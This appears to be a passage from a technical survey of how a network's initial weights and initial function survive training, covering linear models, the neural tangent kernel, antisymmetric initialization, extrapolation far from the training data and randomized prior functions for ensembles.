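Adapting to past gradients doesn't by itself move the weights out of the data span. Vaswani and colleagues prove that the full-matrix versions of AdaGrad and Adam, which use a matrix built from past gradients instead of one divisor per weight, still reach the minimum-norm solution. They also show that projecting the trained weights onto the data span undoes such a shift, giving the minimum-norm solution without changing any training prediction. Projecting only the change in the weights keeps the initial null component. In the example, the change (1, 1) projects to (0.84, 1.12), which is the gradient descent correction.

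Mirror descent preserves a different quantity. It applies a fixed function to the weights, takes the gradient step on the result and converts back. When the function is the logarithm, the weights must be positive, and each update multiplies them instead of adding to them. Gunasekar and colleagues use the training input (1, 2) with target 1 and start the weights at (1, 1). The logarithms of the weights start at (0, 0) and can move only along (1, 2), so the weights have the form (u, u²). They fit the data when u + 2u² = 1, which gives (0.5, 0.25). Gradient descent from the same start would end at (0.6, 0.2).

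The output at the orthogonal input (2, −1) starts at 1. Gradient descent leaves it at 1, but mirror descent lowers it to 0.75 because it preserves the null component of the weights' logarithms, not that of the weights themselves. The endpoint of mirror descent still depends only on the data, the starting weights and the chosen function, not on the step size.

### Noise in the weights and noise from mini-batches

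If we add independent random noise to every weight, some of it falls in the null space, where gradient descent can't remove it. Poggio and colleagues consider a trained linear model that is repeatedly perturbed at random, with gradient descent returning it to zero training error each time. The null component follows a random walk, so after m perturbations its typical distance from its starting value is proportional to √m.

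Suppose each step of the example, with η = 0.02, also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight. Gradient descent keeps the prediction at (3, 4) near 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. At (4, −3), the average prediction is still 4, but its standard deviation reaches 5 after 10,000 steps. Weight decay with ηλ = 0.0001 would limit this standard deviation to about 3.5. It would also shrink the average toward zero, so after enough steps the prediction at (4, −3) would come from the accumulated noise instead of the initial weights.

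*Direction Matters* (2020) points out that mini-batch noise never changes the null component of the weights, the part orthogonal to the data, because it comes only from the random choice of examples. Random errors in the targets don't change it either, because they affect only how much each training vector contributes to the gradient. Noise in the input features changes the vectors themselves, so the updates leave the span of the original data. With the squared loss, independent noise in every feature also shrinks the null component on average, as weight decay does.

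### Stopping before the slow directions converge

Even within the data span, the initial weights can still affect the result if training is short. Advani and Saxe show that with small steps and noiseless targets, the error along an eigenvector of XᵀX is multiplied by e^(−eigenvalue × time), where time is again the number of steps times the step size. At time 100, a direction with eigenvalue 1 has converged, but one with eigenvalue 0.001 keeps e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, of its initial error. Over this run, the second direction acts as if it were part of the null space, though its error would fall to 37 percent by time 1,000.

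The table lists the effects on a linear model. The last column gives the output at (4, −3), except for mirror descent, where the point is (2, −1).

| Training choice | Effect on the null component | Output at an orthogonal input |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches, momentum, learning-rate schedules, clipping of the whole gradient | None | 4 stays 4 |
| Another differentiable loss with a finite minimum | None | 4 stays 4 |
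| Logistic loss on separable data | None, but its share of the weight vector shrinks | 4 stays 4 |
| Weight decay (ηλ = 0.0001, 10,000 steps) | Shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step | 4 becomes 1.47 |
| Penalty on the distance from the start | None | 4 stays 4 |
| Sign descent, and Adam, AdaGrad or RMSProp in the example | Gains a shift | 4 becomes 5 |
| Full-matrix AdaGrad or Adam | None | 4 stays 4 |
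| Mirror descent with logarithms | Changes, while that of the logarithms stays fixed | 1 becomes 0.75 |
| Noise in every weight (standard deviation 0.01, 10,000 steps) | Random walk | 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 |
| Short training | None, and slow directions in the data span also stay near their initial values | 4 stays 4 |

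## Kernel models and very wide networks: the initial function plus a correction

A single weight of a neural network means little by itself, and many different weight vectors can compute the same function. It is therefore more useful to know how the trained outputs depend on the initial function than how the trained weights depend on the initial weights. In a linearized network, we can work out how the outputs depend on the initial function without tracking the weights.

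### How training moves the outputs

From here on, x is again an input, not its feature vector, and X is the list of training inputs x₁, …, x_n. K(x, z) is the tangent kernel at the initial weights. K(X, X) is the n × n matrix of its values on all pairs of training inputs, and K(x, X) lists its values for x paired with each training input.

Suppose a linearized network trains on half the squared error. One gradient step with step size η adds

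η[r₁∇f(x₁; w₀) + … + r_n∇f(x_n; w₀)]

to the weights, where r_i = y_i − f(x_i) is the current residual on example i. The output at x changes by the inner product of this step with the tangent features of x, which is

η[K(x, x₁)r₁ + … + K(x, x_n)r_n]

The weights have dropped out. Each training error moves the output at x in proportion to the kernel between x and that training input.

On the training inputs, the residuals follow the same rule as in least squares, with K(X, X) in place of XXᵀ. If the steps are very small, the residuals at training time t are e^(−K(X,X)t)(y − f₀(X)). Adding up all the changes at x gives

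f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹[I − e^(−K(X,X)t)](y − f₀(X))

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, point out that this solution makes it unnecessary to run gradient descent on the linearized network. The kernel and the initial outputs are enough to compute its output at any time. If K(X, X) has an inverse, the exponential fades and long training ends at

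f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

The second term is the minimum-norm correction, written as a function. At each training input, it equals that example's initial residual, so the trained network fits the data exactly.

### The part of the initial function that survives

Multiplying out the last formula separates the targets from the initial function:

f(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X)]

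The first term is what the trained network would compute if its initial output were zero everywhere. The bracket doesn't depend on the targets. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived this form for infinitely wide networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, interpreted the bracket as the error the same network would make if it started from zero output and was trained to reproduce f₀ from its values on the training inputs. The part of f₀ that remains after training is therefore the part that the kernel can't recover from those values.

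Take a single training input x₁ with K(x₁, x₁) = 1, target 1 and initial output f₀(x₁) = 0.5. The initial residual is 0.5, so the correction at another input x is 0.5 × K(x, x₁). If f₀(x) = −0.3, the outcome depends on the kernel between the two inputs:

| K(x, x₁) | Prediction from a zero start | Surviving part of f₀ | Trained prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 − 0.45 = −0.75 | 0.15 |
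| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.3 − 0.005 = −0.305 | −0.295 |

Training barely changes the output at the dissimilar input. At the similar input, it raises the output by 0.45, from −0.3 to 0.15, which is still far from the 0.9 that a zero start would give. The gap remains because the initial function was 0.5 at x₁ and −0.3 at x, and a kernel under which the two inputs are nearly alike can't reconstruct such a difference.

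### The null space becomes a set of functions

Changing the weights of the linearized network by v adds the function ∇f(x; w₀)·v to its output. The functions produced this way make up the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A function's norm in this space is the length of the shortest v that produces it.

The vectors v in the null space correspond to the functions in the kernel's space that are zero at every training input, and gradient descent never adds any of these functions. Zhang and colleagues prove the counterpart of the "closest solution" result. Training reaches the function closest to f₀ in this norm among all those that fit the data and differ from f₀ by a member of the kernel's space.

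For some networks, the initial function is itself such a weighted sum of tangent features. Satpathi and Srikant (2021), in *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z, and train only the weights that feed into this layer. The output scales in proportion to these weights, so f₀(x) equals ∇f(x; w₀)·w₀. The linearized network is then an ordinary linear model with no separate f₀, and gradient descent on it ends at the null component of w₀ plus the minimum-norm solution, as in least squares. Satpathi and Srikant prove that gradient descent on the real network ends close to this point. Their bound on the distance shrinks like m^(−1/8), where m is the number of hidden units.

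In infinitely wide networks, f₀ usually lies outside the kernel's space. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, prove that for ReLU networks with standard random weights and at least two input dimensions, f₀ is too rough to lie in the space, with probability 1. The solution above still holds because only the correction has to lie in the space. The surviving part of f₀ is still zero at the training inputs, but no correction of finite norm could remove it.

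Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression with Wide Neural Networks*, show that for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input, the norm measures curvature once a straight line is subtracted from the targets. Gradient descent adds to f₀, to within an error of order 1/√m, the least curved function that fits the initial residuals. The distribution of the initial weights determines how much curvature counts at each point. For suitable uniform distributions it counts equally everywhere, and the correction is a smooth curve called a natural cubic spline. If f₀ falls below the adjusted targets at −1, 0 and 1 by 0, 1 and 0, the correction at 0.5 is 0.6875, whatever the value of f₀ there. Any wiggles of f₀ between the training inputs therefore remain in the trained function.

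### When a real network follows the formula

The formula is exact for a linearized network. A real network follows it only to the extent that its tangent kernel stays fixed, and the first proofs kept the kernel fixed by making the network very wide. Jacot and colleagues consider fully connected networks that divide each layer's weighted sums by the square root of the previous layer's width. As the widths of the hidden layers grow to infinity, the initial function does not shrink to zero. It becomes a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The tangent kernel, by contrast, stops being random and stays constant during training. Jacot and colleagues also prove that K(X, X) is invertible for distinct inputs of length 1 if the network has at least one hidden layer and its nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

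Their theorem covers a fixed stretch of training time and widens the layers one after another. Lee and colleagues widen all hidden layers together and cover training of any length. If the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting K(X, X) is positive and the step size is below

2/(λ_min + λ_max)

where λ_min and λ_max are its smallest and largest eigenvalues, the gap between the network's output at a given input and the linearized output is of order one over the square root of the width. Chen and colleagues later proved for ReLU networks that the largest gap over all inputs in a bounded region, at any training time, also goes to zero as the width grows. Their proof allows the network to start from an ordinary, nonzero initial function.

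Experiments agree well with the theory at widths far below what some proofs require. Satpathi and Srikant's guarantee for gradient descent requires a width that grows with the tenth power of the number of examples, which comes to 10²⁰ for 100 examples before other factors. Yet Lee and colleagues found that a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 images, stayed close to its linearization throughout training. They also trained 100 networks with hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the networks' outputs, measured along a line between two training inputs, matched the theory at every stage of training. The error grew with the size of the dataset, but extra width could offset this.

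Width is not the only route to a fixed kernel. Chizat and colleagues derive a more general criterion by comparing how fast the loss falls with how fast the tangent features change. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1, where the derivatives are those of the outputs with respect to the weights. For the product model f(x) = abx with one example at x = 1, κ is |ab − y|/(a² + b²). The two runs in the background section both started with an error of 3. The run from a = b = 1 has κ = 1.5 and its kernel quadrupled, while the run from a = b = 10 has κ = 0.015 and its kernel grew by 3 percent.

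The criterion also explains why proofs that rescale the output assume a zero initial output. Multiplying the output by α divides the ratio of derivatives by α, but it also multiplies f₀ by α. If f₀ is zero on the training inputs, the initial error stays the same, so κ falls like 1/α. Otherwise, the initial error grows with α and κ levels off.

The output scaling that separates lazy training from feature learning in very wide networks also determines the size of f₀. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, multiplying the sum over hidden units by 1/√m makes κ shrink like 1/√m, while the typical size of f₀ doesn't depend on m. Multiplying by 1/m instead, which allows feature learning, makes f₀ shrink like 1/√m. An infinitely wide network of this kind therefore either has a fixed kernel and a nonzero initial function, or learns features starting from the zero function.

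A network built to meet these conditions follows the formula, but the networks people use don't necessarily follow it. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, both normally and with a rescaling that made training lazy. Lazy training lowered test accuracy from 89.7 to 61.7 percent for VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 percent for a ResNet. The lazy networks also fit their training data poorly, reaching only 61 and 55 percent accuracy there, because some eigenvalues of their kernels were tiny. The formula with the exponential is the one that applies to such networks, since training stops long before the exponential fades. Lee and colleagues found that a very wide residual network followed its linearization on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, so networks can be lazy on realistic data, but Chizat and colleagues argue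 that the networks that perform well usually aren't.

Recent work has questioned the term "lazy" more than the formula. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) find that each hidden unit's activation moves less as the width grows, while the total movement of the layer does not vanish. They conclude that the division into lazy training and feature learning may be too simple. Their finding is still compatible with a fixed kernel. If each of m units moves by 1/√m, the layer's activation vector moves by a length of 1, but its own length is around √m, so its relative change goes to zero as m grows.

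They also examine what happens as an infinitely wide network gets deeper. Its kernel gradually loses the ability to distinguish new inputs, and the prediction from a zero start becomes nearly the same everywhere. They prove that ReLU networks avoid this if the depth grows slowly enough with the size of the dataset and training stops at a suitable time. The width must also stay large relative to the depth, because earlier studies they cite found that the kernel otherwise varies strongly between random initializations.

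Lavie and colleagues describe how, outside these limits, the kernel moves toward the target function during training. This can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs if the initial kernel suits the task poorly. Because the kernel changes, the formula with the initial kernel gives the wrong correction, and a formula for these networks has to account for the change.

### The error from a random initial function

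When the kernel does stay fixed, the formula gives the cost of starting from a random function. Zhang and colleagues assume that f₀ averages to zero over random initializations. The surviving part of f₀ then also averages to zero, so it doesn't correlate with the error of the prediction from a zero start, and the expected squared errors add:

expected error = error from a zero start + average squared size of the surviving part of f₀

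In the one-point example with K(x, x₁) = 0.9, suppose f₀ is equally likely to have the values given above or their negatives. The surviving part at x is then −0.75 or 0.75, and the trained prediction is 0.15 or 1.65. If the correct output is 0.8, the squared errors are 0.4225 and 0.7225, which average 0.5725. With f₀ = 0, the prediction is 0.9 and the squared error is 0.01, so the random start raises the average squared error by 0.5625.

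The second term corresponds to the variance that random weights leave in the null space of a linear model. It can't be negative, so a random initial function never reduces the error on average. Zhang and colleagues note that an f₀ containing useful information, for instance from training on related tasks, could reduce it.

Averaging several networks also reduces the error. Lee and colleagues show that, in the limit of infinite width, predictions from randomly initialized networks follow a normal distribution centered on the prediction from a network whose initial function is zero. Averaging M independently initialized networks therefore leaves the first error term unchanged and divides the second by M.

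Lee and colleagues show that this distribution doesn't generally match any Bayesian posterior, so its spread can't be assumed to equal the uncertainty that remains after correctly updating a prior belief on the data. It does match one if only the output layer trains, because the tangent kernel then equals the covariance of f₀. That kernel gives the best linear reconstruction of f₀ from its values on the training inputs. Training all the layers reconstructs f₀ with a different kernel, so at least as much of f₀ remains in the trained function.

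More data reduces the error from the random start, but the reduction can be very slow. For standard ReLU networks, Chen and colleagues prove that the test error falls no faster than

n^(−3/(d+3))

where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. This holds even if the target function is very smooth and training stops at the best time. With 7 input dimensions, halving the error bound takes about 10 times as many examples. With 27 dimensions, it takes about 1,000 times as many. A network that starts from zero output doesn't have this limit and can learn smooth targets faster.

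Chen and colleagues conclude that starting from zero output is better, and that fixed-kernel theory may not explain why real networks work so well, since these networks start from nonzero functions and still learn from inputs with hundreds of dimensions. The second conclusion is less certain, because the proof concerns inputs that fill a region of the full d-dimensional space, and real images may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

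### Setting the initial function to zero

Making the initial weights very small brings f₀ close to zero, but it also shrinks the kernel, which slows training, and makes the linearization inaccurate if the weights are small enough. If a and b both start at exactly zero, the tangent features of the product model abx are zero and it can't train.

Zhang and colleagues instead remove f₀ with what they call antisymmetrical initialization. They make two copies of a network, give both the same random weights, and use the scaled difference of their outputs:

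f_new(x) = [f(x; w) − f(x; w′)]/√2

The two outputs cancel at the start, so the initial function is zero everywhere. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the kernel is unchanged. For example, a product model with a = b = 10 has an initial output of 100 at x = 1 and a kernel value of 200 there. With a second copy, the initial output is 0 and the kernel value is ½ × 200 + ½ × 200 = 200. Both copies then train, and their weights move apart because their outputs enter with opposite signs.

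An older method, the "doubling trick" from the first version of Chizat and colleagues' paper, duplicates only the units of the last hidden layer, giving each duplicate the same incoming weights as the original and the opposite outgoing weight. The initial output is again zero, but the kernel changes. A small change to a weight in an earlier layer affects a unit and its duplicate equally, so the effects on the output cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that at the start, all layers before the last hidden one contribute nothing to the kernel, while the contributions of the last hidden layer and the output layer double. A network with a single hidden layer has no earlier layers, so the trick only doubles the kernel, which speeds up training without changing the final function. In a deeper network, the trick leads to a different correction.

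A third option is to subtract the initial function and train f(x; w) − f(x; w₀), as Chizat and colleagues did in their CIFAR-10 experiments. This leaves the kernel unchanged and adds no trainable weights, but it requires storing the initial weights and running the network twice for each input.

### Early tests of the formula

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions in 2019, soon after the first proofs. One prediction is that, as in linear models, the choice between losses with a finite minimum doesn't affect the trained function. To test it, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 500 units on four points of the curve sin(4x), once on the squared error and once on the fourth power of the error. The two trained functions closely matched at the training points and at 500 test points.

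The prediction doesn't extend to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. As with the logistic loss, a perfect fit would require infinite weights, and the network would leave the lazy regime as its weights grew. Lee and colleagues found that if a network trained with this loss had already separated from its linearization when the outputs began to grow steadily, the gap between the two grew much larger late in training.

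To test the formula, Zhang and colleagues used ten points from sin(4x) and networks with hidden layers of 5,000 units. They trained one network normally and obtained the formula's two zero-start terms by training very wide antisymmetric networks, one on the targets and another on the values of f₀ at the training inputs. The formula closely predicted the normal network's output at the test points. That output oscillated between the training points, and the surviving part of f₀ consisted mostly of its rapid oscillations, which ten points can't determine. The antisymmetric network gave a flatter curve and trained faster than the normal network, a network using the doubling trick, or a control network of twice the size with ordinary random weights.

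They repeated the test on the Boston housing data, with 13 properties as inputs and house prices as targets. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on 400 examples, and the formula again predicted its outputs on the other 106. The antisymmetric network made clearly different predictions and had a much lower test error.

These experiments made the effect of f₀ easy to see by using large initial weights, 10 times their usual size in the ten-point test and 5 times in the housing test. Without biases (the constants added in each layer), scaling the weights by 10 multiplies the initial function by 1,000 in a network with three layers of weights, and scaling them by 5 multiplies it by 25 in a network with two. Larger weights also make training lazier. The results therefore support the formula where its assumptions hold, but the gain from antisymmetric initialization would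 be smaller in a network with ordinary initial weights.

In the last test, which was meant to go beyond the lazy regime, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier with four hidden layers of 400 units on the MNIST digits, using cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer. With antisymmetric initialization, the classifier trained faster and generalized better, and it passed 90 percent accuracy on both training and test images after one pass through the data.

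This network had probably not learned many features by then. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate here was 2 × 10⁻⁷. One pass through the 60,000 training images in batches of 512 takes 118 steps, so a typical weight could move by only about 0.00002. Initial weights of the usual size would be around 0.05 in the middle layers. The test shows that removing f₀ can help with a realistic loss and optimizer, but it is weak evidence about networks whose features change substantially.

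Later theoretical work mostly removed f₀ by assumption. According to Chen and colleagues, most recent papers on the tangent kernel use a "mirrored" initialization, another name for the antisymmetric one, so that standard results on kernel regression apply. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, also assume a zero initial output when they apply the fixed-kernel solution to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. They find that the eigenvalues of K(X, X) fall into two groups. The model first fits the directions with large eigenvalues, which carry general features of the images. Much later, when it starts to memorize, it fits the directions with small eigenvalues, which carry the noise added to particular training images. The same two groups appear in networks trained far outside the lazy regime.

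If such a model started in the lazy regime from a nonzero function f₀, the parts of f₀ along the small-eigenvalue directions would remain, even on the training inputs, until the model began to memorize.

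## Predictions far from the training data in kernel models

Away from the training data, the kernel determines how much of the initial function remains. After long training, a model with a fixed kernel computes f₀(x) plus the correction

α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_nK(x, x_n)

The coefficients α = K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)) are the same for every test input x, so as x moves away from the data, the correction changes only through the kernel values. Kernels differ greatly in how these values behave far from the data.

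### A local kernel brings the initial function back

The Gaussian kernel is

K(x, z) = e^(−‖x − z‖²/(2ℓ²))

where the width ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The kernel is largest when the two inputs coincide, so the closest training examples account for most of the model's response, as Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out. If x is at least a distance d from every training input, the size of the correction is at most

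(|α₁| + … + |α_n|) e^(−d²/(2ℓ²))

The sum in front is fixed once training ends, and the exponential goes to zero as d grows, so the prediction approaches f₀(x) far from the data. A model that starts from the zero function therefore predicts values near zero there, whatever its training targets were.

### In a ReLU network, both parts grow together

A ReLU network without biases behaves differently. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number t multiplies its output by t, and every layer passes this factor on, so f(tx; w) = t f(x; w) for any weights w. Taking the gradient of both sides with respect to the weights gives ∇f(tx; w) = t∇f(x; w), and therefore

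K(tx, z) = tK(x, z)

Moving a test input t times as far from the origin along the same ray multiplies both f₀ and the correction by t, so their ratio stays constant.

For a very wide network with one hidden layer, the kernel has an explicit form. Up to a constant factor, it is

K(x, z) = ‖x‖‖z‖[2(π − θ)cos θ + sin θ]/(2π)

where θ is the angle between x and z. Take a training input x₁ of length 1 with target 1 and initial output 0.5, and test inputs along a ray at 60 degrees to it, where f₀ is −0.3 at distance 1. The kernel between x₁ and the test input at distance 1 is 0.471, so the correction there is 0.5 × 0.471, or 0.236. The table compares this network with a model that has the same f₀ but a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

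| Distance from the origin | f₀ | Correction, ReLU kernel | Trained output, ReLU kernel | Correction, Gaussian kernel | Trained output, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.236 | −0.064 | 0.303 | 0.003 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.471 | −0.129 | 0.112 | −0.488 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1.178 | −0.322 | 0.00001 | −1.500 |
| 10 | −3.0 | 2.356 | −0.644 | below 10⁻¹⁹ | −3.000 |

Direction matters more than distance for the ReLU kernel. The kernel is zero for two inputs 180 degrees apart, so training on x₁ doesn't change the output at −x₁. If a network takes a single number as input and trains only on positive numbers, its outputs for negative numbers stay at their initial values.

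### Linear extrapolation with biases

Most networks have biases, which break the exact proportionality but matter less as the input grows. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on the squared loss in the lazy regime, becomes linear along every ray from the origin. Along the ray in direction v, the slope between the inputs tv and (t + h)v approaches a constant β_v as t grows, and it is within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε.

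The proof treats the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Far along the ray, the extended input (tv, 1) points almost in the direction (v, 0), and the angle between the two is less than 1/t if v has length 1. A hidden unit with weights u and bias b contributes max(0, t(u·v) + b), which bends at most once along the ray. The share of units that bend beyond tv is proportional to this angle, so it shrinks like 1/t, and all the other units are linear from that point on.

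Xu and colleagues use the solution for an initial function of zero. A random f₀ from the same kind of network is made of the same ReLU units, so it also becomes linear along each ray. Starting from f₀ therefore changes the slope β_v, but the prediction still becomes linear.

Any ReLU network of finite size has finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along every direction, but not necessarily near the training data. Xu and colleagues measured how soon this happens in networks with two or four layers, 64 to 512 units wide, trained on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions. They covered more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, took about 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training region, and fitted a straight line. More than 96 percent of the fits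 had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly linear. These networks were finite and trained with Adam or stochastic gradient descent, so the linear behavior doesn't depend on the limits assumed in the proof.

Jin and Montúfar show that, for suitable uniform initial weights, the correction is a weighted sum of the cubed distances ‖x − x_j‖³ plus a linear function. The weights of this sum satisfy conditions that cancel the cubic and quadratic growth, so here too, growth far from the data is only linear. Their guarantee that a wide network follows this formula covers only bounded regions. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) finds that extrapolation is quadratic rather than linear close to the origin, where biases have the most influence.

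Linear extrapolation is wrong for most target functions. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, which is linear along each ray from the origin. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports much smaller extrapolation errors for linear functions than for polynomials of degree 2 and 3.

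The lazy network needs data in enough directions to learn even a linear target. Xu and colleagues prove that it recovers a linear function of d inputs exactly from 2d examples if the examples are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. The negatives are necessary because the kernel between x and −x is zero. With a random f₀, recovery would not be exact in two or more dimensions, because 2d values don't determine f₀ in the directions between the examples. For larger random samples, they prove that the network converges to the linear target if the training region covers every direction. When they restricted some inputs to positive or constant values, the extrapolation error rose sharply.

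Other activation functions change the shape of the continuation but rarely make it correct. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target, for example a tanh network on a tanh target. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured growth on both sides for a GELU network. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other, so this is what we would expect if some hidden units grow in one direction and others in the opposite direction.

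*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) tested GELU and tanh networks, along with several types designed for oscillating or physical data. None of them could extrapolate across a phase transition, a point where a physical system changes its behavior. The paper says regression with fixed features can do better near the boundary because it continues the curvature found in the training region. With a local kernel, this advantage can't extend far because the learned correction soon decays outside that region.

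### One normalization layer keeps the output bounded

Many modern networks contain layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread for each input. If it acts directly on the input, multiplying the input by t has no effect, so f₀ and the correction stay constant along a ray. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps K(x, x) below a constant C for all inputs.

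The correction is then bounded, because it is the inner product of the weight change and the tangent feature vector of x, which has length at most √C. If f₀ is zero, the weight change has length at most ‖y‖/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K(X, X), so the prediction is at most ‖y‖√(C/λ_min) in absolute value. If f₀ is random, its variance at x is at most C, because that variance is the output layer's contribution to K(x, x).

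Ziomek and colleagues show that, without layer normalization, some finite training set makes the average output over random initializations grow without bound. They trained small ReLU networks on sine, linear and quadratic data with five random seeds. Beyond the data, the networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge in a straight line, while the outputs of the normalized networks soon leveled off. They also prove that normalized networks with some weight settings fit the data equally well but have arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere, so the guarantee depends on training as well as architecture.

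### Drift toward a constant prediction

Experiments on images and text seem to contradict linear growth. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the single output that would minimize the training loss if the network ignored its input, which is the mean target for squared loss and the frequency of each class for cross-entropy.

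They tested image and text models on eight datasets with three losses. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews from a different distribution. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the models' predictions came to the best constant. Models that predicted their own error variance predicted a larger variance on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs weren't simply shrinking toward zero.

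Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to features that shrink in magnitude as they pass through the network. The weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar image has less of its activation along these directions, so later layers receive a weaker signal and the biases dominate the output. When they set the activations at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant. They also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to cause errors.

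The two results concern different kinds of distance. Xu and colleagues study inputs that grow without limit along a ray. Adding noise to a photograph or redrawing it as a sketch instead changes the input's direction, while its pixel values stay within a fixed range. Kang and colleagues assume in their theory that inputs have length at most 1. Their basic networks have no biases, so multiplying an unfamiliar input by 1,000 would also multiply the output by 1,000. The output can therefore be small for an unfamiliar direction and still grow linearly along it.

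Xu and colleagues assume a fixed tangent kernel, whereas Kang and colleagues assume a deep network trained for a long time on an exponential loss, which drives each weight matrix toward a single dominant direction. In the lazy regime, the weight matrices stay close to their random initial values, so features do not fade through this mechanism.

A fixed kernel can produce a similar drift if the model has a trained output bias. Such a bias adds a constant s to the kernel. Suppose we add it to a Gaussian kernel and the n training inputs are so far apart that the Gaussian part is close to zero between them. Solving for α then shows that the correction far from all of them is

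ns/(1 + ns) × (average initial residual)

With 100 examples and s = 1, this is 99 percent of the average residual. If f₀ is zero, the model predicts almost exactly the mean target far from the data, which is the best constant prediction under squared loss. If f₀ is random, the model predicts f₀(x) plus a constant, so its outputs still vary across unfamiliar inputs. The convergence that Kang and colleagues observed therefore suggests that little of f₀ remained in their networks' outputs. Their experiments don't show whether training removed it or it was small from the start.

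Tabular foundation models, which predict from a table of labeled examples supplied as input, can also make constant predictions, through a different mechanism. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows that if a query is so unusual that the model's attention weights hardly distinguish between the examples, the output no longer depends on the query. All such queries then get the same class probabilities, so the model always chooses the same class, and its accuracy equals the frequency of that class among these queries.

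### Disagreement between random seeds

Networks trained with different random seeds start from different initial weights, and so from different initial functions f₀. For very wide lazy networks, *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) attributes the uncertainty in the predictions to the surviving part of f₀, since the prediction from a zero start is the same for every seed. Two such networks, once trained, therefore agree at the training inputs and differ elsewhere by the difference between their surviving parts.

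With the Gaussian kernel, the part of f₀ that survives training approaches f₀ itself far from the data, so predictions there vary across seeds as much as they did before training. With the ReLU kernel, the standard deviation across seeds grows in proportion to distance. In the example with one training input, it is 0.57 at distance 1 along the 60-degree ray and 5.7 at distance 10.

This behavior gives a theoretical reason for using a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random initializations, to measure uncertainty. A large spread among their predictions suggests the data don't determine the answer. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) uses the formula for the spread to estimate the variance of an infinite ensemble with a single trained model.

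In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) make the random part that survives training explicit by adding a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each network in the ensemble. They then train the original network so that the sum of the two fits the data. In the kernel formula, this replaces f₀ with f₀ + p, where p is the prior function. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, adding suitable noise to the targets and penalizing the trained part makes each sum an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. The method also makes it possible to enlarge the random function without enlarging the trained network's initial weights.

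Prior functions were developed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the program has seen no reward yet, all the networks in an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, so the program has no reason to explore. With prior functions, at least one network is likely to predict a high reward somewhere the program has not visited.

Osband and colleagues tested this on a task with N steps, each a choice between left and right. Only moving right every time earns a positive total reward, so random exploration takes on the order of 2^N attempts. For ensembles of 20 networks with prior functions, the learning time grew roughly as N³ for N up to 60. Ensembles without prior functions failed on the larger problems, and so did ensembles with a penalty that pulled the weights toward their initial values. On a task that required swinging up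 and balancing a pole, only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward.

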